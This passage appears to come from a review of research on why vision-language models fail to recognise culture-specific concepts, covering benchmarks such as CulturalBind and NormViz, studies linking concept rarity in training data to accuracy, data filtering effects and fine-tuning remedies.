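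A fair control would ask the model to name a concept from a written description, such as "What do you call a South Indian wind instrument with a wooden body and a flaring bell?" If Gemma 3 27B answered 80% of such questions correctly, its difficulty would be in recognising pictures, whereas a score of 45% would point to difficulty in producing names. CulturalBind does not include this test, although its 5,321 questions about the appearance of concepts contain much of the material needed for one.

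The paired factual questions partly avoid the objection, since they ask for a region or a date rather than the concept's name. But the model may still need to identify the name to reach the answer. GPT-4o's high score on *CROPE*, where the model only has to confirm a name, also suggests that producing names is part of the difficulty.

The other objection is that filtering the questions probably widened GPT-5.2's own gap. Nikandrou and colleagues removed questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without the picture. This is sensible, because such questions do not test recognition, but GPT-5.2 would probably have got them right in both versions. If so, and if they made up a share $f$ of the original set, the gap before filtering was $(1-f)$ times the measured one. For example, removing a fifth of the questions would have widened a gap of 22 points to 27.5.

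The filter's real effect was probably much smaller. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 for up to five questions per concept, and 5,298 remained after filtering, an average of 4.86 per concept. If they ran the prompt once per concept and GPT-5.2 returned no more than five questions each time, the filter removed at most 152 questions, which would have widened the gap by less than a point. The filter did not affect the naming test. Because GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, the text version may have been easier for it than for the other models.

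### The same question in words and in pictures

A larger set of paired questions comes from *MMA-ASIA* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 27,000 questions about eight Asian countries in ten languages. *MMAC* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) published the same benchmark as MMAC-bench, but lists Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models where the earlier paper lists Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each country, 500 multiple-choice questions about pictures also have a text-only version with the same answer options. For example, one question shows a picture of an attraction and asks about the local delicacies of the city where it stands, while the text-only version names the attraction, West Lake in Hangzhou.

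The table gives averages over the eight countries for the questions in English. In the last three columns, an answer counts only if the model's explanation is also right, as judged by AI models.

| Model | Picture | Words | Difference | Picture, explained | Words, explained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 52.6 | 61.6 | 9.0 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 55.9 | 62.9 | 7.0 | 41.9 | 54.5 | 12.6 |
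| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 54.8 | 58.3 | 3.5 | 43.9 | 47.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B (2025) | 48.8 | 55.0 | 6.3 | 37.5 | 44.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2 11B (2024) | 35.0 | 38.5 | 3.5 | 18.9 | 25.0 | 6.1 |

All five models did better with words than with pictures, but the gap was much smaller than on CulturalBind. The answer options probably explain part of this, because a model that cannot identify a pictured building may still pick out the plausible dish from the list. The larger gaps for Claude and GPT-4o in the explained columns are consistent with this. Many of the pictures also show famous sights or historical figures, which are better documented than regional stews.

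Pictures sometimes helped. When the questions about Singapore were in Tamil, GPT-4o scored 62.4% with pictures and 53.6% with words, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.8% and 52.4%. A picture can evidently make up for a name written in a language the model reads poorly. In English, both models' scores for Singapore were nearly the same with pictures as with words.

Zheng and colleagues looked at cases where Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly when a question was asked in words but wrongly when it was asked with a picture. The most common cause was a failure to understand the picture. In one case, the model mistook Erlang Shen, a figure from Chinese mythology, for the Monkey King because it overlooked the dog that identifies Erlang Shen. But sometimes the model recognised the subject and still answered wrongly, as when it identified a statue of the general Guan Yu and then invented facts about his battles.

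To test whether the picture was causing such inventions, the researchers took 200 questions that the model had answered correctly when asked in words but with invented facts when shown the picture. They had the model describe the picture, then removed the picture and let the model continue from its own description. It now got 77 right (38.5%). So models do sometimes recognise a thing but fail to recall what they know about it, even though the CulturalBind averages show little sign of this. The 38.5% may somewhat overstate the picture's effect, because the researchers chose questions the model had failed, and it might have got some right on another attempt with the picture still there.

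*BLEnD-Vis* reports the opposite result. The models Tan and colleagues tested did much better when a picture replaced the name of a food or sport. Kimi-VL, a small open model from 2025, went from 52% to 83%. Taken at face value, this would mean that models know everyday culture better from pictures than from names.

GPT-4o probably answered the picture questions in *BLEnD-Vis* by using regional clues in the generated pictures, since what it knew in text made little difference. The published averages imply that it answered 96% of the picture questions correctly when it had got the text version right, and 85% when it had got the text version wrong. *BLEnD-Vis* therefore measures how well models read regional clues, and gives little evidence of whether they can connect a rare concept to its name. In CulturalBind, by contrast, the picture replaces the rare name, which is the best clue in the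 question.

It does contain some evidence on whether the direction of a question matters. The models averaged 54% when the text question gave the region and asked for the food, and only 2 points less when it gave the food and asked for the region. This does not settle the objection to CulturalBind, because choosing among four printed answers is easier than producing a rare word, and because the average combines large changes in opposite directions for different regions. Reversing the question raised the score for the United States from 65% to 77% and lowered the score for North Korea from 49% to 35%.

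### Seeing a gesture and knowing what it means

Understanding a scene often takes more than recognising the objects in it. In Japan, giving someone a plate with four fish on it is offensive, because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", while a plate with three fish has no special meaning. *NormViz* (September 2026) tests such distinctions with 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries, where the pictures in each pair differ in one culturally relevant detail. For each picture, the model is given the country and must classify the behaviour as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral. It scores only if it classifies both pictures in a pair correctly.

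Random guessing would get one pair in nine right, or about 11%. Gemini 3 Flash (2025) did best with 25.3%, ahead of the open Qwen2.5-VL 7B with 23.0% and GPT-5.2 with 22.7%. Six of the 21 models did worse than chance. This can happen because the two pictures in a pair never have the same label, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

To find out how much of the failure came from not recognising what the pictures showed, the researchers replaced them with written descriptions, such as "A pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice". GPT-5.2's score doubled to 45.3%, the highest of any model, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose to 40.8%. Recognising the pictures was clearly an obstacle, but knowing and applying the norms was a larger one, because GPT-5.2 still got more than half of the pairs wrong when given the descriptions.

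The descriptions also tell the model which detail matters, because they are the prompts the researchers used to generate or find the pictures. They mention the chopsticks, for example, and leave out the wallpaper. *NormViz* therefore treats these scores as upper bounds, which strengthens the conclusion about norms. Some of the remaining errors may reflect the labels, since people can disagree about whether a custom is significant or neutral, although the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least two of three annotators from the country agreed.

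Using descriptions instead of pictures helped GPT-5.2 most in identifying offensive behaviour. Its F1 score rose from 17.9 to 56.5, a much larger increase than for neutral or significant behaviour. When given a picture, the model would therefore be unreliable at warning a user that a gift could offend, even where it knows the rule.

Only 7.2% of the pairs consist of real photographs. Google's Imagen 3 generated both pictures in 65.2% of the pairs, and in the other 27.6% Gemini 2.0 Flash made the second picture by editing a generated one. The models did worse on real photographs. Gemini 3 Flash had an average F1 of 58.4 on generated pictures and 37.0 on photographs. Its 25.3% may therefore overstate how well it would do in ordinary use, though the estimate for photographs is rough because it rests on only about 240 pairs.

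The ranking of countries is unusual. Most models did worse on Kenya, India and Indonesia than on the benchmark as a whole, as one might expect. But 15 of the 21 models also did worse on the United States, which came near the top in most tests of objects and facts, and few did worse on Brazil or Egypt. Chance may have played some part, since there are only 92 American pairs. A model can also know a country's objects well without knowing which of its gestures people would notice.

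### Knowing the context and not using it

The *NormViz* results don't show whether a model that misjudges the plate of four fish never learned the Japanese association or learned it but didn't apply it. Results from Zheng and colleagues point to missing knowledge. They broke multi-step questions into simple ones about single facts and tested four language models on both. In English, Claude Sonnet 4 got at least one simple question wrong in 62.1% of cases, and got them all right but failed the full question in only 2.6%. For the other models and languages, the share of cases with only the full question wrong ranged from 1% to 11%.

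Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, found the opposite pattern for facts that are easy to know. They wrote conversations in which a user hints at their country, for instance by mentioning a thermometer bought from the French shop Fnac. The user then asks about a picture, and the model has to reply in the units used in that country, such as degrees Celsius for France. The test covers ten countries and five kinds of measurement, including prices and distances.

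When asked, the best model of each family named the user's country correctly about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two. The same models chose the right unit much less often. When the prompt told them to work out the user's background before answering, they chose the right unit about as often as they named the right country, so the gap did not come from a lack of knowledge about the units. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models lagged behind even with this instruction. The models tested included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) and the open Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4.

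The two results are compatible. Nearly every model has learned that France uses Celsius, so a model can fail only by not applying that fact, whereas models lack many facts about Mongolia or Indonesia. Units are also a very different subject from festivals and instruments, and the clues to the user's country are in the conversation rather than in the picture. But the method would carry over to *NormViz*. If a model scored higher when asked what the number four means in Japan before seeing the plate, that would show it had known the norm and failed to use it.

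## Whether rarity in the training data causes the gap

A model that can describe a nadaswaram but fails to recognise one has probably seen few captioned pictures of it. Researchers have tested this explanation by comparing how often concepts appear in training data with how accurate models are on them, and by training models on different data and measuring what changes. Nearly all of this work concerns image encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP, not complete vision-language models.

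### Counting concepts in the training data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets appear in five collections of captioned pictures, which range from 3 million to 400 million picture-caption pairs. To find the captions that mention each concept, a program reduced the words in every caption to their dictionary forms and indexed them. If a concept's name had several words, the program looked for captions containing all of them. A tagging model called RAM++ then marked which of the concepts each picture shows.

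A pair counted towards a concept's frequency only if both its caption and its picture matched the concept. This matters because captions on the web often describe something other than the picture. In 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the collection, the caption and the picture had no concept in common.

The researchers grouped the concepts by frequency and tested ten CLIP encoders on them. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the frequency rose tenfold:

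$$\text{accuracy}=a+b\log_{10} f$$

Here $f$ is the number of matching pairs, $a$ is a starting level and $b$ is the gain per tenfold increase. With invented values of $a=10$ and $b=12$, the formula gives:

| Matching pairs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 58 |
| 100,000 | 70 |

Udandarao and colleagues emphasise that, under this relation, steady gains need exponentially more data. The relation also implies that adding pictures of a rare concept improves performance far more than adding the same number of pictures of a common one. In the example, 9,900 extra pairs add 24 points for a concept that had 100, and half a point for one that had 100,000. Collecting ten times as much data for every concept would add 12 points to both and leave the gap unchanged.

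The formula describes averages over groups of concepts, so it can be far off for any single concept. Over two-thirds of the 4,029 concepts had almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the collections. The same concepts tended to be rare across collections, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between them, so a developer can't expect to make up for concepts missing from one web collection by adding another.

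Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, counted only captions but handled names more carefully. They had ChatGPT list synonyms for each concept, searched the captions for all of them, and used the language model Llama 2 to discard false matches, such as "tiger shark" or "Tiger Woods" in a search for tigers. Accuracy was again higher for concepts that appeared more often. CLIP averaged up to 80% on ImageNet but scored below 10% on more than ten of its 1,000 categories, including the night snake. GPT-4V and LLaVA, two vision-language models from 2023, also failed to recognise a night snake.

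Sampling evenly from the web doesn't remove the imbalance. The data for CLIP and for MetaCLIP, a reconstruction of CLIP's data, were collected with the aim of having similar numbers of image-text pairs for each of 500,000 search phrases. Parashar and colleagues found from MetaCLIP's statistics that each phrase could have up to 20,000 pictures but the average was about 1,200. More than half of the phrases, including "poke bonnet", a traditional hat, had fewer than 50.

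### Rare or just difficult

Rare concepts could be hard to recognise for reasons other than their rarity. Udandarao and colleagues built a 130,000-picture test called "Let It Wag!" from the 290 concepts that were least frequent across the collections. The 40 encoders they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. But some of the concepts, including the worm snake and the tropical kingbird, look a lot like other snakes and birds, so part of the drop must come from this resemblance, as with *CROPE* and POPE. Among the larger encoders, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on "Let It Wag!", so the gap shrank as encoders improved.

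Two further checks make it less likely that the relation between frequency and accuracy is a coincidence. Models might do well on frequent concepts only because the training data contain near-copies of the test pictures. The researchers therefore tested an encoder trained on 200 million pictures minus the 50 million most similar to the test pictures. Its scores fell substantially, but accuracy still rose with frequency. They also tested encoders that other researchers had trained on 30 million artificial pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts, and found the same pattern. This second check is stronger because a concept that is rare on the web need not be rare in an artificial collection. However, image generators are also trained on web data and may draw rare concepts badly.

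A small experiment by Parashar and colleagues comes closer to showing cause and effect. An encoder classifies a picture by comparing it with a list of names, and they replaced each name with its most frequent synonym. For example, "cash machine" became "ATM", which is ten times as common in the captions. This gave higher accuracy on their test sets than even the prompts that CLIP's developers had refined by hand over a year. The pictures and the encoder had not changed, so the gain must have come from the names. It seems an encoder can recognise a thing under one name and miss it under another. The same substitution isn't possible for the nadaswaram, which has no everyday English name.

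### Counts of cultural concepts

Most of the concepts in these studies are not culture-specific. The test sets cover subjects such as objects, scenes, birds, cars and aircraft. One consists of dishes, but nobody chose the concepts in any of the sets for belonging to a particular community.

The same methods would also be hard to apply to the nadaswaram. RAM++ has to recognise an instrument to count it, so it would tend to undercount the things models recognise worst. Counting captions avoids that problem but relies on a language model to list every name and spelling of the instrument, including those in Tamil script.

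Some studies of text-only models have counted cultural items directly. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) examined the foods and garments that a language model names for 110 cultures. Cultures that appear more often in the pretraining text tended to have a larger share of answers that the model had memorised as belonging to them. The United States is one of the most frequent cultures in the data, but only 3% of its answers were of this kind, and nearly 96% were items that the model associates loosely with many cultures. American food and clothing may be so common in the text that the model no longer associates them specifically with the United States.

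*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found a more direct exception to the frequency relation. It compared models' handling of Arab names, foods and places with how often these occur in a large web corpus. In Arabic, the models did worst on the most frequent ones, and were more likely to prefer a Western alternative to these in a sentence about an Arab setting. In English, the same happened with some names and places whose translations have more than one meaning. A model can learn little about a dish or town whose name occurs millions of times if that name also has other meanings.

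Broader properties of a dataset predict a model's performance on cultural tests even less reliably. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) correlated linguistic features of text datasets with scores on these tests. On JETHICS, one of the Japanese tests, the correlation with the main group of features was −0.53 for Mistral models and 0.53 for DeepSeek models. Both estimates had wide margins of error that included zero.

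### English-only training data

Training experiments can show what happens when the data change and everything else stays the same. Pouget and colleagues, whose encoder mistook the Milad Tower for the CN Tower, trained three SigLIP encoders on English pairs and three on a global collection with all captions machine-translated into English. Every encoder processed 10 billion pairs. These are the average accuracies:

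| Test | English only | Global, translated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8 | 49.5 | +5.6 |
| MaRVL concepts | 68.3 | 70.0 | +1.7 |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 50.0 | +1.4 |
| Common objects from six regions (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.8 | +1.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 68.2 | −2.1 |

All five differences are statistically significant. On Dollar Street, the English-only encoders scored 29.9% on the poorest group of homes and 62.4% on the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. The gap was 27.4 points for the encoders trained on global data. So filtering out other languages causes part of the gap, but most of it remains without the filter.

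The MaRVL result is the most relevant to culture-specific concepts because native speakers chose the concepts, and the gain on it is modest. The gain on landmarks is much larger, but each landmark is a single object rather than a category with many instances.

The language of the captions also affected accuracy. When the researchers left the global captions untranslated, accuracy on landmarks was only 2.3 points higher than with English-only data. The test uses the landmarks' English names, and an encoder trained on Persian captions may never have learned to connect those names with the pictures.

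Translation made little difference when the task didn't involve names. In a test called geo-localisation, a simple classifier learns from a few example photographs to predict the country from the encoder's vectors. With 25 examples per country, accuracy on GeoDE was 23% for the English-only encoders and 37% for the global ones, whether or not the captions were translated. The encoders had learned from the pictures what different countries look like, regardless of the caption language.

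### Recovering the loss on ImageNet

Pouget and colleagues then tried to get the benefits of both collections by training an encoder on the global pairs and switching to only English ones for the last sixth of the steps. Its ImageNet accuracy was 70.3%, about the same as with English data throughout. Its accuracy on landmarks was 45.9%, 2 points above the English-only encoders but well below the 49.5% of the global ones. English fine-tuning therefore recovered the ImageNet accuracy lost by training on global pairs, but gave up more than half of the improvement on landmarks.

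Mixing the two collections from the start, with five parts English to one part global, worked about as well (70.3% on ImageNet and 46.4% on landmarks). An advantage of fine-tuning is that developers can apply it to an existing global encoder. Whether a 2-point loss on common objects is acceptable depends on priorities, which come up again with the arguments for pluralistic representation.

The researchers also report that starting with English data and adding global data later does not close the gap on cultural tests. Their figures for landmarks support this only when the global phase is short. An encoder that spent the last sixth of its training on global data scored 46.2%, but one that spent the last third on it scored 49.2%, about the same as an encoder trained on global data throughout. The data used near the end of training seems to matter a great deal, whichever collection comes first.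 Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so differences of a point could be due to chance.

### From 10 billion to 100 billion pairs

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested whether more data would help models with rare concepts. Their dataset, WebLI-100B, contains 100 billion image-text pairs in many languages, not filtered for quality. They trained SigLIP encoders of three sizes on the full dataset and on random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion pairs.

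Every encoder processed 100 billion pairs, so those trained on the 10-billion sample went through it ten times. A rare concept therefore came up about equally often in training on the sample and on the full collection. The full collection supplied ten different pictures of a noken for every one that the sample repeated ten times.

The researchers compared the results for 10 and 100 billion pairs. Tests that they call Western-centric, such as ImageNet, showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.9), while tests of cultural diversity improved (*p* = 0.002). These are the accuracies of the largest encoder:

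| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| Finding captions (MSCOCO) | 51.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Landmarks | 51.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Common objects (GeoDE) | 94.0 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Guessing the country (Dollar Street) | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| Guessing the country (GeoDE) | 43.1 | 49.8 | 52.4 |

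Wang and colleagues conclude that data on this scale are vital for inclusive systems, and attribute the gains partly to long-tail cultural concepts that models need a great deal of data to learn. The table only weakly supports this, because the largest gains were in guessing where a photograph was taken, which an encoder might do from floor tiles or the colour of the light without recognising any of the objects.

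Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs added 3.6 points on the location tests and 0.5 points on the recognition tests, averaged over the three encoder sizes. The same kind of significance test on the nine recognition results alone gives a *p*-value of about 0.1. On Dollar Street objects, the middle-sized encoder got slightly worse. None of these tests counts how often a concept occurs or measures accuracy on rare ones separately. For particular traditions, such as an Igorot dance from the Philippines, the researchers show only a few pictures of where the encoder directs its attention.

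The effect on inequality was also small. For the three encoders, from smallest to largest, the gap between the richest and poorest homes on Dollar Street went from 29.9 to 29.0 points, from 29.8 to 30.4 and from 33.0 to 32.1. Wang and colleagues report that performance disparity improves, and the regional gaps on GeoDE did shrink, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. For the smallest encoder, however, the gap shrank mainly because accuracy on European pictures fell from 94.0% to 93.3%, while accuracy on African ones rose by less than half a point.

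The clearest evidence on rarity comes from their language tests. Telugu accounts for about 0.04% of the collection, or very roughly 400,000 pairs in the smallest sample, 4 million in the next and 40 million in the whole. The largest encoder matched pictures to the right Telugu captions 4%, 27% and 35% of the time, respectively. The encoder and the amount of training were the same each time, so the improvement came from having more distinct Telugu pairs. The first tenfold increase helped much more than the second, whereas the log-linear formula predicts equal gains. The pictures in this test are not especially tied to Telugu culture, though, so it mostly measures how well an encoder has learned the language.

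### Carrying the gains into a complete model

A better encoder may not produce a better vision-language model. Wang and colleagues built versions of PaliGemma with their middle-sized encoders, then trained each version further on a range of tasks. When they kept the encoder unchanged during this training, the average scores were 75.1 for the 1-billion sample, 73.7 for 10 billion and 75.3 for the full 100 billion. After allowing for noise, the researchers saw no consistent gain from using more data.

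On MaRVL, the one task with culturally chosen concepts, going from 10 to 100 billion pairs raised the score by 0.4 points when the encoder was kept unchanged and by 0.2 when it was trained with the rest of the model. This is only weak evidence against a benefit, because MaRVL's main task needs only true-or-false answers and none of the tasks asks for the name of a rare dish or instrument. An encoder might also learn what a thing looks like while the language model still fails to name it, as in the tests that separate knowing a concept from recognising it. Still, users rely on the complete model, and the experiment did not show that the gain carries over from the encoder.

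### What quality filters remove

Most web captions describe their pictures badly, so developers often use an existing CLIP model to select which picture-caption pairs to train on. They keep a pair if the model's vectors for the picture and the caption are similar enough. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited this method on DataComp's CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs, where the standard filter keeps the top 30%. It found that the filter was more likely to keep data related to Western countries. Some groups that were already scarce in the raw collection also lost a larger share of their data, which the researchers call exclusion amplification.

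Filtering training data by CLIP score can make rare concepts even rarer. If CLIP hasn't learned the word "nadaswaram", it will tend to give a correctly captioned photograph of one a low score, and the next model will have even fewer examples to learn from. Hong and colleagues audited the data but did not train models on it, so their results don't show how much the filtering lowers accuracy.

Wang and colleagues did measure the effect on accuracy. They trained middle-sized encoders on three collections of 5 billion pairs. One was a random sample of English pairs, one consisted of English pairs that CLIP had selected, and one of pairs selected by a classifier that the researchers had trained on raw multilingual web data. The first two differ only in the filter. The researchers don't say that the third was limited to English, so its results may also reflect a different mix of languages. These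 are accuracies after 30 billion training examples:

| Test | Random sample | CLIP filter | Own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Landmarks | 55.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 50.6 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Guessing the country (Dollar Street) | 27.5 | 17.2 | 12.2 |

The CLIP filter slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet and somewhat reduced it on landmarks and household objects. The researchers' own classifier gave little more than half the random sample's accuracy on landmarks, but the best accuracy of the three on household objects, including in poor homes. Apart from language, one possible explanation is that the classifier favored captions that describe what is visible ("a stone tower at sunset") over captions that name it. Such a filter would help a model learn about beds and stoves but make it much harder to learn what a particular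 tower is called, or presumably to learn the word "nadaswaram".

So a single average for cultural diversity can hide opposite effects. The researchers' average got worse with both filters, mostly because encoders became much worse at guessing locations.

Filtering alone does not determine whether global data is useful. Pouget and colleagues removed about 60% of their pairs with a filter they had trained on global data, and encoders trained on the remaining global pairs still did better on the cultural tests than those trained on the remaining English pairs.

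### Showing rare languages more often

A developer who can't find more Swahili picture-caption pairs can repeat the existing ones. Wang and colleagues took seven languages that together made up 0.8% of their data, including Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Maori, and raised each to 1% of the encoder's training examples. With the full collection, average accuracy at matching pictures and captions in these languages rose from 25.0% to 29.9%, while in the other languages it fell by 0.3 points. For Swahili, the share of pictures matched to the right caption rose from 21% to 34%.

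Average accuracy on cultural diversity rose by 0.7 points. It fell slightly with the two smaller samples, so Wang and colleagues overstate the result when they report a significant improvement. The rise came largely from a 4.5-point gain in guessing countries on GeoDE, and accuracy on Dollar Street objects didn't improve.

Repetition also has limits. Maori accounted for about 0.001% of the pages, or very roughly a million pairs in the full collection, and the encoder would have been trained on each pair about a thousand times. It still found the right picture for a Maori caption only 3.8% of the time, up from 0.4%.

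The language shares may also explain why removing the English-only filter raised accuracy on MaRVL's Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese concepts but made little difference to the Tamil and Swahili ones. In WebLI-100B, Indonesian and Chinese each account for more than 3% of pages and Turkish for 1.6%, while Swahili accounts for less than 0.05%. If Pouget and colleagues' dataset had similar proportions, removing the filter added very few pictures with Swahili captions. A developer who stops discarding non-English text will mainly help cultures that already have a substantial presence online.

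### Keeping every rare concept

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, changed the balance between common and rare concepts within each language. They compiled lists of terms in more than 300 languages from Wikipedia and multilingual dictionaries, and counted how many captions contain each term. A caption with a term that occurs $n$ times then gets into the training data through that term with probability

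$$p=\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n}\right)$$

where $t$ is a threshold. For English captions in the original MetaCLIP, $t$ was 170,000. A term found in 17 million captions would bring in about 1% of them, while a term found in 2,000 captions would bring in all of them. Other languages have fewer captions, so a threshold of 170,000 would hardly thin out their common terms. The researchers therefore set $t$ separately for each language, so that rare terms make up about 6% of the matches in all of them.

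They then compared encoders that had each processed about 13 billion pairs, either English or worldwide. Accuracy on landmarks rose from 52.8% with English data to 65.8% with worldwide data, a far larger gain than in the earlier experiment. Accuracy on Dollar Street was 37.2% in both cases, and on GeoDE it rose by less than a point. Landmarks may benefit most because people tend to caption them by name, often in the local language, whereas a photograph of a stove rarely has an informative caption in any language.

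*CVQA*, which has questions about 30 countries, would have been a better test of cultural knowledge, but the researchers give no score on it for the English-only encoder. They do report that, in a small encoder, using the separate thresholds instead of one threshold for all languages raised the *CVQA* score by 1.3 points in English and 0.1 points in the local languages. Protecting rare terms in this way did very little for questions about local culture, at least at that size.

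The loss of accuracy on common objects that Pouget and colleagues found seems to depend on a limited training budget and a small encoder, and a developer willing to pay for more training can avoid it with a larger encoder. At 13 billion pairs, the worldwide encoder scored 79.5% on ImageNet and the English one 80.4%. When Chuang and colleagues increased the worldwide training to 29 billion pairs, so that the encoder saw as many English pairs as before, it scored 81.3%. A smaller encoder with the same extra training still scored 0.7 points below its English counterpart.

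### What correlation and experiment establish

Counts of individual concepts show that accuracy rises with frequency across thousands of concepts and across encoders and collections, but they don't show how much of the gap would disappear if the rare concepts became common. The training experiments do show cause and effect, but only for whole collections. Dropping the English filter changes the landmarks, dishes, houses and caption wording all at once, so the resulting gain can't be attributed to the frequency of any one concept.

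An experiment could combine the two. Researchers could choose a hundred instruments and dishes that are well covered in a large collection, randomly select some of them, delete 50%, 90% or 99% of their pairs, and train an encoder on each version of the collection. Because the selection would be random, the concepts' difficulty and lookalikes could not explain the result. Researchers could then build the same encoders into a complete vision-language model to test whether the effect persists. None of the studies above does this for cultural concepts.

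Rarity is still very probably one cause of the gap. An encoder can't learn a name that never appears with a picture in its training data, and the Telugu results show that adding distinct examples can help even when the amount of training stays the same. It is much less certain how much of the gap rarity explains. For concepts that native speakers chose as common in their culture, the best experimental estimate is the 1.7-point gain on MaRVL. That gain came from removing a language filter, which added few examples for the least documented cultures.

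## Attempts to close the gap after training

Changing the pretraining data helps only future models. Developers can train an existing model further on cultural material (fine-tuning), change a small part of its weights to correct one error (knowledge editing), or have a search system add relevant text to its prompt (retrieval). Fine-tuning has produced the largest reported gains, but much of the improvement seems to come from learning the test rather than the concepts.

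### Fine-tuning on pictures of cultural concepts

*CultureVLM* collected five pictures from Google Images for each of 19,682 concepts, training on four and keeping one for testing. One pass through about 197,000 questions raised LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) from 51% to 88% accuracy at naming what a picture shows, slightly above GPT-4o (2024) at 85%. Llama-3.2 11B (2024) rose from 72% to 89%. Across all question types, LLaVA scored 7.7 points higher on the Americas than on Africa before this training, and the difference afterwards was 0.2 points.

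However, every test concept was also in the training set, with different photographs. This shows that a model can learn thousands of concepts from a few pictures each, but not that it gets better at concepts it hasn't trained on. To find out, the researchers also trained LLaVA on one continent at a time. These are its scores for naming pictures:

| Trained on | Africa | Asia | Europe | Americas | Oceania |
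|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 85.8 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 71.4 | 69.7 |
| Asia | 75.8 | 88.6 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 75.3 |
| Europe | 77.6 | 75.6 | 86.9 | 75.6 | 76.1 |
| Americas | 75.4 | 73.2 | 72.5 | 86.0 | 76.1 |
| Oceania | 64.1 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 65.3 | 84.0 |

On average, the models scored 86% on the continent they had trained on and 72% on the others. LLaVA had started at 51%, so the gain on the other continents was about 60% as large as the gain on the training continent. *CultureVLM* attributes this to links between cultures, which may be part of the explanation, but pictures from Oceania can't teach a model much about Ethiopian dishes. The models probably also learned how to handle this kind of question, since GPT-4o wrote the questions for both training and testing.

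Two other results support the same conclusion. Training on 5% of the examples, which could cover at most half of the concepts, worked almost as well as training on all the examples. LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 10 points lower than the 7B version on the knowledge questions before fine-tuning, but one point higher afterwards. The larger model is unlikely to have had less cultural knowledge, so the format probably caused its lower initial score.

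CVQA is a better test of whether the gains carry over, because people wrote its questions separately. The fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B improved on it by 7% on average. No fine-tuned model lost more than 0.9 points on either of two general tests, one on science questions and one on reading text in pictures.

### Fine-tuning on facts from Wikidata

Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, worked on a much larger scale, building a dataset of 22 million questions called CulturalGround. They selected things that Wikidata links to any of 42 countries, downloaded pictures of them from Wikimedia Commons, and used templates to turn Wikidata's facts into questions in 39 languages. They then used language models to make the wording more natural and keep the thing's name out of the question, so that answering requires the picture. Finally, they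 used vision-language models to filter out questions that didn't fit their pictures.

Nyandwi and colleagues used it to fine-tune Pangea 7B, an open model that already had some cultural training. In *PANGEA*, Yue, Song and colleagues (2025) had trained that model on 6 million examples, about a quarter of them based on web pictures whose captions a language model had linked to a specific country. To keep the new model, CulturalPangea, from forgetting its general skills, Nyandwi and colleagues mixed 5.8 million of the old examples into the training. Scores on two general multilingual tests fell 2% to 3% early on and then recovered.

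CulturalPangea raised the average score over seven tests from 55.3 to 60.3, but the gains were uneven. It gained 15.1 points on MERLIN, which tests recognition of named entities, but only 2.2 on CVQA and 1.6 on MaRVL. Without MERLIN, the average gain would be 3.3 points.

The contents of CulturalGround probably explain this. When Nikandrou and colleagues sorted its better-documented entries by type, individual people were by far the largest group, followed by administrative areas and infrastructure. A model trained on the dataset therefore mostly learns to recognise particular people and places, not kinds of thing such as the nadaswaram. On ALM-bench, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 71.8% on heritage questions but barely changed on festival questions.

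Nyandwi and colleagues describe CulturalPangea as the best open model on CVQA, but in their own results it scored 59.1 and Llama-3.2 11B scored 69.6. A newer or larger model can evidently outperform an older one that has been fine-tuned on cultural data.

CulturalPangea also improved on languages outside the training data, by an average of 3.3 points across 17 such languages in ALM-bench. The largest gains were in Scots Gaelic (11.1 points) and Assamese (10.4), whose close relatives Irish and Bengali are in CulturalGround. The smallest were in Filipino (0.4) and Sanskrit (0.6).

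### Fine-tuning on social norms

The training set that accompanies *NormViz* is more carefully separated from the test material. The researchers started with CANDLE, a collection of statements about cultures extracted from web text, and had GPT-4o remove norms that also appear in the test. They then generated 64,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used to make the test pictures, and added explanations of what each picture shows and whether the behaviour is appropriate.

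Fine-tuning raised the share of picture pairs that Qwen3-VL 4B (2025) classified correctly from 14.9% to 27.7%, and the 8B version's share from 19.6% to 26.7%. Both ended slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash (2025), which scored 25.3%.

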